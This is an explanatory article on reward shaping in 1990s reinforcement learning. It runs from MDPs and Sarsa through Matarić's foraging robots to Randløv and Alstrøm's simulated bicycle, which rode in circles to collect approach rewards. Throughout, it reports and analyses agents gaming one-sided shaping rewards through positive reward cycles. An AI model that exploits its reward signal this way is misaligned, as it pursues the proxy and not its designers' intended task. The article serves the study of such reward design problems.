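# Reward shaping loops in 1990s reinforcement learning and the origin of potential-based shaping

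## How reinforcement learning works and why rare rewards make it slow

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards for partial progress, so that the program can start learning before it first completes its task. In the 1990s, some programs repeatedly collected these extra rewards without completing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated bicycle being trained to ride to a goal went round in circles. A soccer-playing program reportedly vibrated against the ball. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if the extra reward for each move is a difference between numbers assigned to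 the states before and after it.

### States, actions and returns

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

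In a simple example, an agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is in the opposite corner. The state is the cell the agent occupies. Its four actions are to move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The task reward R, which defines the task, is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of this kind of task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, the rewards, and a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Here, the agent's cell is enough. If the goal opened only to an agent that had first fetched a key, the state would also have to include whether the agent holds the key.

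One run from the start to the goal is an episode. Theorists model the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no further reward. This lets them use the same formulas for both these tasks and tasks that have no natural end.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or for choosing among the actions with given probabilities. "Always go east until the wall, then north" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the four directions at random". To compare policies one needs a measure of how well a run went, and that measure is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

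G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that crosses the floor by a shortest route of eight moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent that takes twenty moves has a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14.

Without the discount, both runs would have a return of 1. Sutton and Barto use this in an exercise where a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, does not discount, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but every escape earns the same total however long it takes. Either a discount or a reward of −1 for every step would fix this. The same mismatch between what a designer wants and what the rewards encourage later caused the problem with the bicycle.

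### Values and the Bellman equation

The return is calculated for a single run, and a value function predicts it. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy. The Q-value is defined for a state and an action together, as the expected return from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards.

Suppose the agent stands next to the goal and will act as well as possible after its next move. Stepping into the goal has a Q-value of 1. Stepping directly away has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward then comes on the third move instead of the first. An agent that knows the optimal Q-values, written Q\*, can look up the four values for its cell and choose the move with the largest, without planning a route or knowing where its moves lead.

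The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is a possible next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

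Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step into the goal succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The value of that step is the average over both outcomes, Q = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q, since after a slip the agent faces the same choice again. Solving gives Q = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976, compared with 1 on the dry floor. The unknown appears on both sides, as it generally does in Bellman equations, because the value of each state depends on the values of its neighbours.

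For 25 cells, a computer can solve the system of equations directly. In larger tasks it usually can't, because the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities or there are too many states. Sutton and Barto estimate that backgammon has about 10²⁰ states and that the fastest computers would need thousands of years to solve its equations. So the agent has to estimate the Q-values from its own experience.

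### Learning from experience with Sarsa

The method behind the bicycle was a form of Sarsa. Rummery and Niranjan introduced the algorithm in 1994 under the name "Modified Connectionist Q-learning", and Sutton gave it the shorter name two years later, after the five items that each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q and, after every move, makes one correction:

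Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one that combines the reward r just received with the current estimate for the next state and action. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random so that it keeps discovering alternatives. Q-learning, a close relative from 1989, differs only in using the best next action in the brackets instead of the one the agent actually takes.

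Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. On the first run that reaches the goal, the last move has an error of 1, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. No other estimate changes, because every earlier move brought no reward and led to a state whose estimates were still zero. On the second run along the same route, the estimate for the move before last rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Each further run along this route changes the estimate of one earlier move, so the estimate for the first of the eight moves stays at zero until the eighth success.

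Eligibility traces shorten this process. A trace is a fading mark on each state and action the agent recently visited. When an error occurs, the agent corrects all the marked estimates at once, in proportion to the strength of their marks. The marks fade by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. Sarsa with traces is called Sarsa(λ), and it is the version Randløv and Alstrøm used. With λ = 0.9, the mark on the first move has faded to 0.81⁷, about 0.23, by the time the agent enters the goal, so the first success raises that move's estimate to about 0.11. Sutton and Barto recommend traces as the first defence against long-delayed rewards.

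### How long a random agent takes to find a reward

Traces don't help before the first reward, because there is no error to spread. While every estimate and reward is zero, the bracket in the Sarsa update is also zero, so the agent learns nothing from moving. The grid has a sparse reward, which means the task reward is zero almost everywhere. In *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Whitehead (1991) worked out that a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero walks at random until it happens to reach the goal.

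How long that takes depends heavily on the task. On the five-by-five floor, a random agent can produce 4⁸ = 65,536 different sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them lead from corner to corner. If the experimenter stops every episode after eight moves, about one episode in 936 succeeds. On an eleven-by-eleven floor, with episodes of twenty moves, about one in six million succeeds.

Stopping the agent so early is harsh, though. Left to wander, a random agent crosses the small floor in about 107 moves on average, which is no hardship for a computer. An open floor is a forgiving place: from a cell in its interior, two of the four moves lead nearer to the goal and two lead away. Many tasks are less balanced, and a corridor shows what the balance is worth. Put the goal at one end and the agent at the other, and suppose that two random moves in three lead away from the goal (at the far wall, such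 a move leaves the agent in place). The first cell of progress then costs 3 moves on average. The second costs 9, because the agent slips back twice on average for each advance and has to win the first cell again each time. The third costs 21 and the fourth 45, each figure being 3 more than twice the one before. With even odds the costs are only 2, 4, 6 and 8. Adding them up gives the average number of moves before the first reward:

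| Distance to the goal | Half of moves lead away | 55% lead away | Two in three lead away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 45 | 171 |
| 10 | 110 | 254 | 6,108 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,788 | about 6.3 million |
| 40 | 1,640 | about 168,000 | about 6.6 trillion |

Whitehead proved the general result for an idealised class of tasks in which every action has an inverse and the proportions of moves towards and away from the goal are the same everywhere. In these tasks, if random actions increase the distance to the goal more often than they reduce it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. He thought random actions usually have this effect in practice. For example, an engine has to be assembled in a fairly strict order, so a robot that fits parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to take the correct next step. Grids, the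 field's favourite test, therefore tend to understate the difficulty of random search.

Koenig and Simmons (1996) qualified his result in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. They proved that the same kind of learner becomes tractable if the designer penalizes it for every action, or merely starts its estimates at different values. On the grid, if each move earns a reward of −1, the estimate for any action the agent has tried drops below zero, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero. The agent therefore favors untried actions, and its random walk becomes more like a systematic search. So the exponential times come from a particular combination of rewards and starting values, not from trial and error as such. But a systematic search still has to get through the states, which is infeasible in a problem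 with anything like the 10²⁰ positions of backgammon.

### Extra rewards for progress

The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for getting warmer. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the technique as supplementing the natural reward of a problem with additional rewards for progress towards a good solution, and traces the inspiration to animal training. (The psychologist B. F. Skinner used "shaping" for something slightly different, a gradual change in what the trainer rewards as the animal improves, and Sutton and Barto keep the word for that.) A shaping reward F is an extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. The agent then learns from the sum:

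R′ = R + F

On the grid, F might be 0.1 for every move toward the goal and 0 for every other move. Two of the four actions in the starting corner now earn an immediate reward, and the first time the agent tries one of them, that action's estimate rises from 0 to 0.05. The agent can now start learning on its first move rather than around its hundredth.

The agent, however, maximises the sum R′ and cannot separate its two parts, so it cannot tell that the designer meant F only as a hint. Sutton and Barto advise against using rewards to convey how to do a task. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. The number of captures in a game is limited, but an agent that can undo its progress and make it again can collect extra reward without limit. A positive reward cycle is a sequence of states that returns to its start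 and yields a net positive reward on each round. On the grid, one step towards the goal and one step back form such a cycle, since the two moves together yield 0.1 and leave the agent where it began.

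## Shaping as researchers practised it from 1992 to 1997

### Successive approximations in animal training

Animal trainers faced the problem of rare rewards long before programmers did. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner described how to teach a pigeon to peck at a particular spot in its cage. The pigeon may never peck there on its own, so the trainer first gives it food whenever it turns slightly towards the spot. Once the bird does this often, the trainer gives food only when it moves towards the spot, then only when it comes close, and finally only when its beak touches the spot. Psychologists call this the reinforcement of successive approximations, where "reinforcement" means a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent.

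Withholding food matters as much as giving it. A pigeon can earn food by turning towards the spot, turning away and turning back again, but only during the first stage. After that, the trainer expects more and no longer rewards turning alone.

### What the word came to mean in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers used "shaping" for two techniques. In staged training, the agent learns an easy version of the task, then harder versions until it reaches the full task. Progress rewards, the extra rewards described in the previous section, apply to the full task from the start. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, use the animal trainers' definition. They observe that reinforcement-learning authors more often restrict "shaping" to methods that merge the extra reward and the task reward into a single signal, and they advise against merging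 the two when the extra reward comes from a human trainer.

The corridor from the previous section shows how many moves staged training can save. Two random moves in three led away from the goal, and an agent ten cells away needed 6,108 moves on average to find its first reward. Suppose the designer starts with a corridor one cell long and adds a cell at the far end each time the agent has learned the way out. In each new cell, the agent needs 3 random moves on average to make the right one, and from there it already knows the way. The ten stages take about 75 moves in total. The task reward stays the same, so the agent has no extra rewards to collect.

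With progress rewards, the designer doesn't have to build stages, but the rewards usually stay in place. As late as 2002, *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* described earlier shaping functions as static, meaning that the extra rewards do not change as the agent gains experience. The agent is like a pigeon whose trainer keeps rewarding every turn of the head. Whether it can exploit these lasting rewards depends on what happens when it moves away from the goal.

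Take the grid again, with its reward of 1 for entering the goal and an extra 0.1 for every move towards it. An agent next to the goal can step in and earn 1.1. It can also step away and come back for ever, which earns 0.1 on every second move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second plan has a return of about 0.47, so the agent does better to finish. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same plan has a return of

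0.1 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5

and the best policy is to stay out of the goal. The balance tips at a discount factor of about 0.956. Now let every move away from the goal cost 0.1. A round of stepping away and back then brings −0.1 + 0.099, a small loss, and the agent does better to finish under either discount. A designer who rewards approach and ignores retreat can therefore get away with it in one setting and fail in another, with no change to the extra reward itself.

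### Gullapalli and Barto's graded training

Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto, at the University of Massachusetts, used shaping in the animal trainer's sense in their 1992 paper *Shaping as a Method for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*. They taught a simulated robot hand to press calculator keys by starting with easier approximations to the full skill.

Gullapalli had already devised a learning rule for tasks of this kind, where an action is a quantity such as a force and the agent cannot try every option. As Barto (2003) explains in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, a unit in a neural network computes an output from its inputs and adds a random number to it. If the result is good, the unit shifts its future outputs for similar inputs in the direction of the random change, and if the result is bad, it shifts them the other way. The random part shrinks as learning proceeds.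 The reward has to be higher for nearer misses, because if every miss earned the same reward, the unit could not learn to favour changes that brought the finger closer to the key.

Barto's example of such graded feedback is a 1993 experiment in which Lipitkas and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated arm to a target. The network chose six numbers that fixed the whole movement in advance. After the movement, it received a score of at most 1, which was lower the further the hand ended up from the target and the faster it was moving as it passed the target. The network needed a few thousand movements to become reasonably accurate, including on targets it had not practised. The experiment had no separate penalty for moving away from the target. It didn't need one because the score came only once, at the end, so the network gained nothing if the hand approached the target twice in the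 same movement.

In a staged scheme like Skinner's, a loop stops earning rewards for a different reason. An agent that keeps repeating an early approximation is rewarded only until the trainer raises the standard. This protects against loops only if the trainer does raise the standard and the agent is good enough by then to meet the new one.

### Matarić's foraging robots

Maja Matarić, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with real robots, which cannot practise for thousands of episodes. She published her approach in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) and described the full experiment in her thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994).

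Up to four wheeled robots with grippers had to find small pucks and carry them to a home region. Matarić kept the problem small by having the robots learn when to use each of four ready-made behaviours, but not how to steer or grip. The behaviours were wandering without collisions, spreading out from other robots, going home, and resting. The choice depended on whether the robot had a puck, was at home, was near another robot, and was in the "night-time" of its internal clock. These four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, so with four behaviours the table had 64 entries. Picking up a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles were built in.

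Even so, she expected a single reward for delivering a puck to be too little. Other robots kept getting in the way, the sensors were unreliable, and a robot might do the right thing for a long time before it was rewarded. She therefore gave positive rewards for picking up a puck, dropping one at home and waking up at home, and negative rewards for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else.

To these she added what she called progress estimators, which reward or punish a robot while a behaviour is still under way. One of them applied whenever a robot was carrying a puck:

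- n, a positive number, if the robot had moved nearer to home
- f, a negative number, if it had moved farther away
- 0 otherwise

The other applied whenever a robot was near another robot. It gave a positive reward if the distance between them had grown and a negative one otherwise. In both cases, Matarić penalised movement in the wrong direction.

She did so to protect the robots from lucky accidents, not because of loops. If only delivery earns a reward, a robot that happens to wander into the home region with a puck will associate success with wandering, and will need many more trials to correct the mistake. A reward for each step homeward outweighs the accident, because going home earns it consistently and wandering does not. Steady feedback also outweighs an occasional false signal from a sensor. The robots also used the estimators to decide when to stop a behaviour and choose another,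 which they did if it made no progress for a set time.

Matarić compared three versions, running twenty fifteen-minute trials of each. She had worked out by hand the best behaviour for each of the 16 situations, and she measured how much of this policy the robots had learned.

| Rewards | Learning method | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck | Q-learning | At most one third |
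| Five events | Adding up rewards | At least half, about 60% on average |
| Five events and two progress estimators | Adding up rewards | At least two thirds |

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is striking, but it mixes two changes, since the robots in the top row also used a different learning method. Only the lower two rows isolate the effect of the progress estimators. There the guaranteed difference is small: from about 60% to at least two thirds is roughly one more situation out of 16. Better evidence comes from *where* the robots improved. With the estimators, they quickly learned what to do when carrying a puck, even though radio delays often made their position estimates wrong. They took longer to learn how to look for pucks, a part of the task for which Matarić had no measure of progress. This is the pattern one would expect if the estimators were doing the work. (She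 discarded runs in which sensors failed persistently, and her measure was agreement with the policy she had derived, not the number of pucks the robots brought home.)

Matarić's *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996) reported the same comparison and a second task, in which two six-legged robots learned to push a long box towards a light. Each robot chose between pushing, pausing and turning, and had to take account of what the other was doing. The robots again learned from a combination of events and progress estimators.

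### Whether a loop could pay Matarić's robots

Matarić's formula specifies the signs of n and f but not their sizes, so the penalty for retreat does not by itself rule out a loop that gains reward. A robot with a puck that takes one step towards home and one step back receives n + f. If n = 1 and f = −1, it gains nothing, but if f = −0.5, it gains 0.5 on every loop.

Making the penalty for moving away from home equal to the reward for approaching it does not always prevent a robot from gaining reward by going back and forth either. If the robot gains or loses a fixed amount at each time step, it can approach slowly and retreat quickly. Ten slow steps toward home at +1 each and five fast steps back over the same ground at −1 each give a net reward of 5. The gain disappears if the reward and penalty are proportional to the distance covered, because the robot covers the same distance in both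 directions. Matarić tried both fixed and graded rewards, but she was looking for differences in the speed and stability of learning, and found that changing the relative weights of the rewards improved neither.

The estimator for avoiding other robots has another gap, because it applies only at close range. Suppose a robot just outside that range steps in and then steps out again. If the conditions at the start of a step decide whether the estimator applies, the robot gets no penalty for stepping in but earns a reward for stepping out. A robot that maximised its return could therefore approach other robots repeatedly to collect the reward for moving away.

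Matarić's robots were poorly placed to discover any of this. They could choose only whole behaviours, and none of the four consisted of going to and fro. Their learning method also looked no further than the present. For each combination of conditions and behaviour, a robot simply added up the rewards it had received:

A(c, b) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Here c stands for the conditions, b for the behaviour and T for the number of rewards so far. After trying every behaviour once in a given situation, the robot chose the one with the highest total. The method passed no credit back to earlier behaviours, so in the example of the close encounter, the behaviour that brought the robot into range would receive none, however often a reward followed.

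Sarsa and Q-learning pass credit back to earlier steps, so on the grid with one-sided progress rewards, a step away from the goal acquires a positive value because the agent can then earn 0.1 by coming back. Matarić wrote that her formulation was "compatible with any reinforcement learning approaches", and it can indeed be combined with any of them. But her results came from a method that could hardly have exposed a loop, so they are weak evidence of what would happen with a method that could. The 1998 bicycle experiment combined Sarsa(λ) with a reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away.

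### Robots with a trainer

Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot Shaping*, worked more like animal trainers, using reinforcement to train simulated and real robots towards a behaviour chosen in advance. They published a book under the same title in 1998. Shalizi notes in a review of it, *Crawling Towards the Light*, that they took the word "shaping" from Skinner and avoided programming the behaviour explicitly.

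Their learning program, Alecsys, was a classifier system, in which a population of if–then rules compete to control the robot and a genetic algorithm replaces weak rules with new combinations of strong ones. Most of the experiments concerned simple reactions to what the robot currently sensed, though one gave it a basic memory. When the target behaviour had several parts, the robot had to learn both the separate responses and how to coordinate them. Dorigo and Colombetti found that it learned best when its architecture and the training strategy both matched the structure of the behaviour, and that results from simulation carried over smoothly to real robots.

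This makes the trainer's plan part of the design, and the plan determines whether a robot can gain reward by repeating a loop. Suppose a robot is learning to approach a light. If the trainer rewards every move towards the light and ignores every move away, the robot can collect reward by moving back and forth, which is the same problem as on the grid. If the trainer punishes each retreat by as much as the approach was rewarded, the robot gains nothing from the loop. Both trainers teach the same behaviour in the same order, so matching the training to the structure of the behaviour gives no reason to choose one over the other.

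Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, built a computational model of animal shaping. They used a commercial research robot, the RWI B21, which started with an innate behaviour consisting of a sequence of actions and the conditions that allow each one to begin. The program then edited this sequence in response to well-timed reinforcements from the trainer. The robot learned several distinct tasks from the same innate behaviour, and the model reproduced some basic phenomena of animal learning.

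Here the trainer rewards acceptable approximations to the target, and doesn't need to penalise a retreat as long as the trainer keeps raising the standard. The drawback is that somebody has to watch the robot and judge when it is ready for the next stage. Much of the appeal of a progress estimator is that it needs no supervision, but this also means nobody is there to stop the rewards when the robot has found a way to earn them repeatedly for the same progress.

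### The textbook's advice and the missing proof

In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1998, Sutton and Barto already warned against using rewards to convey how to do a task, such as rewards for capturing chess pieces or controlling the centre of the board. An added reward changes what the agent is learning to maximise. A designer can instead put useful knowledge of the task into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, which affect where learning starts.

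Matarić had considered this position and rejected it for robots. She accepted that a rich reward function biases what a robot can learn, and that designers usually build such functions ad hoc. But she thought that with minimal rewards, a robot in a noisy world could not learn at all. Her results with the single delivery reward lend this some support, though the learning method also changed, which makes it hard to say how much.

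Sutton and Barto were concerned with what an agent ends up doing if it learns perfectly, and Matarić with whether it learns anything in fifteen minutes, so they could both be right about the same reward. Designers needed a way to tell which extra rewards would speed up learning without changing its result, but neither the warning nor the experiments supplied one. The chess example shows that a plausible subgoal can mislead an agent, but it doesn't provide a way to tell harmful subgoals from harmless ones.

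By 1997 the case for shaping rested on practical results. Extra feedback had helped robots learn tasks that they otherwise learned slowly or incompletely, and Matarić expected her methods to accelerate learning in any domain. Her main worry was that noisy or inconsistent rewards might cancel the benefit, but they did not in her experiments. She argued that her rewards were consistent because they all served the same overall goal. That is a reasonable argument about the designer's intentions, but the to-and-fro reward on the grid is also meant to serve the overall goal, and it can still make avoiding the goal the best policy.

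Nobody had proved a general condition under which adding a shaping reward to the task reward leaves an agent's optimal policies unchanged. Whitehead's results, and those of Koenig and Simmons, concerned how long an agent takes to reach a goal. Matarić could check her robots against a policy she had worked out by hand, because there were only 16 situations to consider. For a task with thousands of states, a designer had no such policy to check against and could discover a faulty reward only by watching what the agent learned to do.

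## The bicycle that rode in circles, 1998

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm discovered that their reward was faulty when a simulated bicycle that was supposed to ride to a goal went round in circles. Randløv was then a doctoral student in the reinforcement-learning group that Alstrøm supervised at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. In the first of two tasks, the agent only had to keep the bicycle upright. In the second, it also had to ride to a goal a kilometre away. The circling happened in the second task but is hard to understand without knowing what the agent did and did not learn in the first.

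### The simulated bicycle

The bicycle was a set of equations of motion for a machine and its rider, moving at about 2.8 metres per second, or 10 kilometres an hour. The front fork was vertical, a simplification that made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle harder for the agent to ride (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel*, a Danish magazine article whose title means "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle").

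At each time step the agent received five numbers:

- the angle of the handlebars
- the speed at which the handlebars were turning
- the bicycle's lean, measured from the vertical
- the speed at which the lean was changing
- the acceleration of the lean

Randløv and Alstrøm divided the range of each number into a few intervals. Each combination of intervals counted as one state, so the agent could keep its estimates in a table, as on the grid. None of the five numbers gave the bicycle's position or heading. This hardly matters for balancing, since a bicycle is equally easy to balance whichever way it is heading.

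The agent then chose a torque for the handlebars (left, right or none) and, at the same time, a displacement of the rider's weight (left, right or centred), which gave it nine possible actions. Randløv gave the agent control of the rider's weight because a cyclist at a good speed often turns by leaning slightly into the bend rather than by turning the handlebars. She and Alstrøm also added random noise to the displacement, so the same action in the same state did not always have the same effect.

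### Learning to balance

The reward for balancing was −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. A beginner received the penalty within seconds, by falling, even though this reward looks as sparse as the one on the grid. In Randløv's account, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, which takes two and a half seconds. Each ride ended with a penalty that the agent could learn from, so balancing needed no added reward for partial progress.

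The learning method was Sarsa(λ), with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv's follow-up on the same balancing task, gives the step size as 0.5. Each recent state and action has an eligibility trace, which determines how much a later outcome changes its estimated value. The trace shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, at every step, so it is down to about half after 11 steps and a hundredth after 75. When the bicycle fell, this mainly changed the value estimates of the last few dozen actions.

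The discount limits how far ahead the agent looks in much the same way. A fall 100 steps ahead counts as −0.37, and one 500 steps ahead as −0.007. This short view is good enough for balancing, because an agent that always avoids the next fall never falls, but it is a handicap for reaching a distant goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm considered the task learned when the agent stayed up for 1,000 seconds, a ride of 2.8 kilometres, and they averaged their results over 40 agents. Each ride began at the same spot. Randløv's article shows one learner's routes from above. The first rides are short and tangled, later ones cover 30 to 40 metres, and the last fill a picture whose height represents three quarters of a kilometre.

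Accounts differ on how many rides the agents needed. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that an earlier reinforcement-learning approach took 1,700 practice rides. Randløv's article gives an average of about 500 falls. Both figures may be right, for different versions of the experiment. Her article doesn't mention the noise, and it describes traces that typically take about 35 steps to halve, whereas the published settings give 11. The follow-up makes 1,700 more believable than 500 for the settings given above. Randløv reports there that a change to the learning method roughly halved the learning time on the bicycle, and her chart of learning times runs from 500 to 2,500. The halved time fits on that chart only if the normal time was around 1,000 or more.

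### Rewarding the approach and ignoring the retreat

In the second task the goal lay 1,000 metres from the start. A beginner that falls within 7 metres gets nowhere near it, and even an agent that never fell would seldom reach it by chance. Balancing can also conflict with steering towards the goal. Randløv remarks in the follow-up that an agent about to fall has to ignore the goal's location and carry out a sequence of actions to recover, and that information about position might only distract it. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Weyrer et al., 2024) reports that the 1998 experiment used one network for balancing and another for steering towards the goal.

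To guide the steering, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress. Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quote their account. In the first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent then "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". They add that the reinforcement function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

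This is the same one-sided reward as in the grid. The agent rides in circles because a bicycle cannot reverse, so to repeat its approach it has to turn round, ride back and turn round again.

The bicycle circled only in the first experiments. Randløv and Alstrøm report in their abstract that they solved the combined problem of balancing and then driving to a goal, and their explanation of the circling suggests how to improve the reward.

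The simplest correction is to penalise the agent as much for each metre it moves away from the goal as it is rewarded for each metre it moves closer. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of the lap and 60 metres farther away during the other, so the rewards for a full lap add up to zero. The reward for each move is then proportional to the change in distance, which makes it a difference between two numbers that depend only on the bicycle's previous and current positions. Apart from the discount factor, this is the form that Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires.

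A reward that penalizes riding away from the goal can still encourage riding in circles. Suppose the reward at each step is 4 − ψ², where ψ is the angle, in radians, between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal. The agent earns 4 for riding straight at the goal and loses almost 6 for riding directly away. The average of ψ² around a full circle is π²/3, or about 3.29, so a bicycle circling at a steady speed earns an average of 0.71 per step. (With 3 in place of 4, a lap would lose reward.) Because a lap earns a positive total, the reward cannot be a difference of the kind just described, since such differences cancel around any closed path. Riding straight at the goal earns far more per step than circling, but those rewards end when the bicycle arrives.

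### Whether circling was the best policy

A reward function that rewards circling does not necessarily reward it most, as a simple calculation (not Randløv and Alstrøm's own) shows. Suppose the agent receives a reward of c for each metre it gets nearer to the goal and nothing for getting farther away. If the goal lies outside the circle, a lap of radius 30 metres is 188 metres long and earns 60c, or about 0.32c per metre. The average is the same for any radius r, because a lap earns 2rc over 2πr metres, which is c/π per metre. Riding straight to the goal earns c per metre, about three times as much, but only until the agent reaches the goal.

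Without a discount, circling earns more than riding straight if the agent has enough time. The straight ride earns a total of 1,000c. A circling agent passes that total after about 17 laps, or 3.1 kilometres, which takes 19 minutes, and keeps earning. If an experimenter stopped every ride after 1,000 seconds, as in the balancing task, the circling agent would have earned only about 890c.

A discount changes the comparison, because most of what the circle earns comes late. Let d be the distance the bicycle covers in one time step and T the number of steps a straight ride takes to reach the goal. The return of the straight ride is

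cd(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = cd(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

and the return from circling for ever, with the reward spread evenly over the lap, is

(cd/π)/(1 − γ)

Circling has the higher return only if 1/π is greater than 1 − γᵀ, which means that γᵀ must exceed about 0.68. (A further reward for reaching the goal would raise the bar, so leaving it out favours the circle.)

With the discount factor of 0.99 from the balancing task, γᵀ stays above 0.68 for at most 38 steps. To cover a kilometre in 38 steps, the agent would have to travel 26 metres between decisions. At 2.8 metres per second that takes more than nine seconds, which is too long to keep this bicycle balanced. In its first 151 rides, the agent always fell before reaching 26 metres. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the exact length of the time step. If the agent used a similar discount for the ride to the goal, circling was not the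 best way to collect the approach reward.

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent discounted future rewards far too heavily for circling to be the best policy. At ten decisions a second, the straight ride takes 3,571 steps, and circling earns a higher return only with a discount factor above about 0.9999.

### Why the agent might circle anyway

If riding straight was worth more, the agent had failed to find a better available policy. The discount helps explain this failure too. The calculation above spreads the reward evenly over the lap, but the agent earns all of it on one side of the circle and none on the other. How much the agent would gain by leaving the circle therefore depends on where it is and how heavily it discounts later rewards.

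An agent heading straight at the goal can keep that heading or follow its usual circle of radius 30 metres. It loses something by circling only once the circle has bent noticeably away from the straight line. If the agent makes a hundred decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 cuts a reward one second away to 37% of its weight. The bicycle travels less than 3 metres in that second, and over that distance the two routes are nearly the same.

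An agent that has just started riding away from the goal earns nothing for the next 94 metres of its circle, which take 34 seconds. It could shorten the wait by turning more sharply, but it has to learn this from rewards that arrive long after the turn. The following table gives the size of both effects for a discount factor of 0.99 and a speed of 2.8 metres per second.

| Decisions per second | Steps in a straight ride to the goal | Share of return lost by circling, for an agent heading at the goal | Weight of the next reward, for an agent starting its retreat |
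|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 357 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3,571 | 37% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 35,714 | 0.9% | 0.000000000000002 |

In the top row, which is unrealistic for a bicycle, the agent has a strong reason to straighten out. In the bottom row, the agent would have to detect a difference of less than 1% while random noise disturbs its balance, and it has practically nothing to learn from while riding away from the goal. The more often the agent makes a decision, the less the approach reward can do to break a habit of circling. Besides cancelling the net reward for each lap, a penalty for moving away from the goal would have helped here because the agent would have received it as soon as the bicycle started to head the wrong way.

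The penalty for falling could also have made circling the better policy. In the bottom row, the total advantage of riding straight is about 0.024c. If c were 0.01, an extra chance of falling of roughly one in four thousand would cancel it. So if the agent was slightly less likely to fall on its circle than on a straight course, circling might have maximized the sum of all its rewards, even though it was a poor way to earn the approach reward. The reason for circling would then be the fall penalty rather than the approach reward.

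A bicycle like this one might well circle without any encouragement. A bicycle in a steady turn has to lean inwards, at an angle whose tangent is v²/(gr), where v is the speed, r the radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 2.8 metres per second, the lean is 0.9 degrees for a circle with a radius of 50 metres and 2.3 degrees for a radius of 20 metres. An agent that held the bicycle a degree or two off the vertical on average would therefore ride circles about the size Randløv and Alstrøm observed.

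The balancing task did not penalize such a lean as long as the agent didn't fall. The agent also had no information about its heading, so it could not have detected that it was riding in circles. It learned how to respond to left and right leans from separate entries in its table. Unless a designer builds in the symmetry, small differences between the two sides are likely to remain, and even a small difference adds up to a steady turn over several hundred metres. This is consistent with Cook's complaint that the earlier learner still could not ride in a straight line after all its practice.

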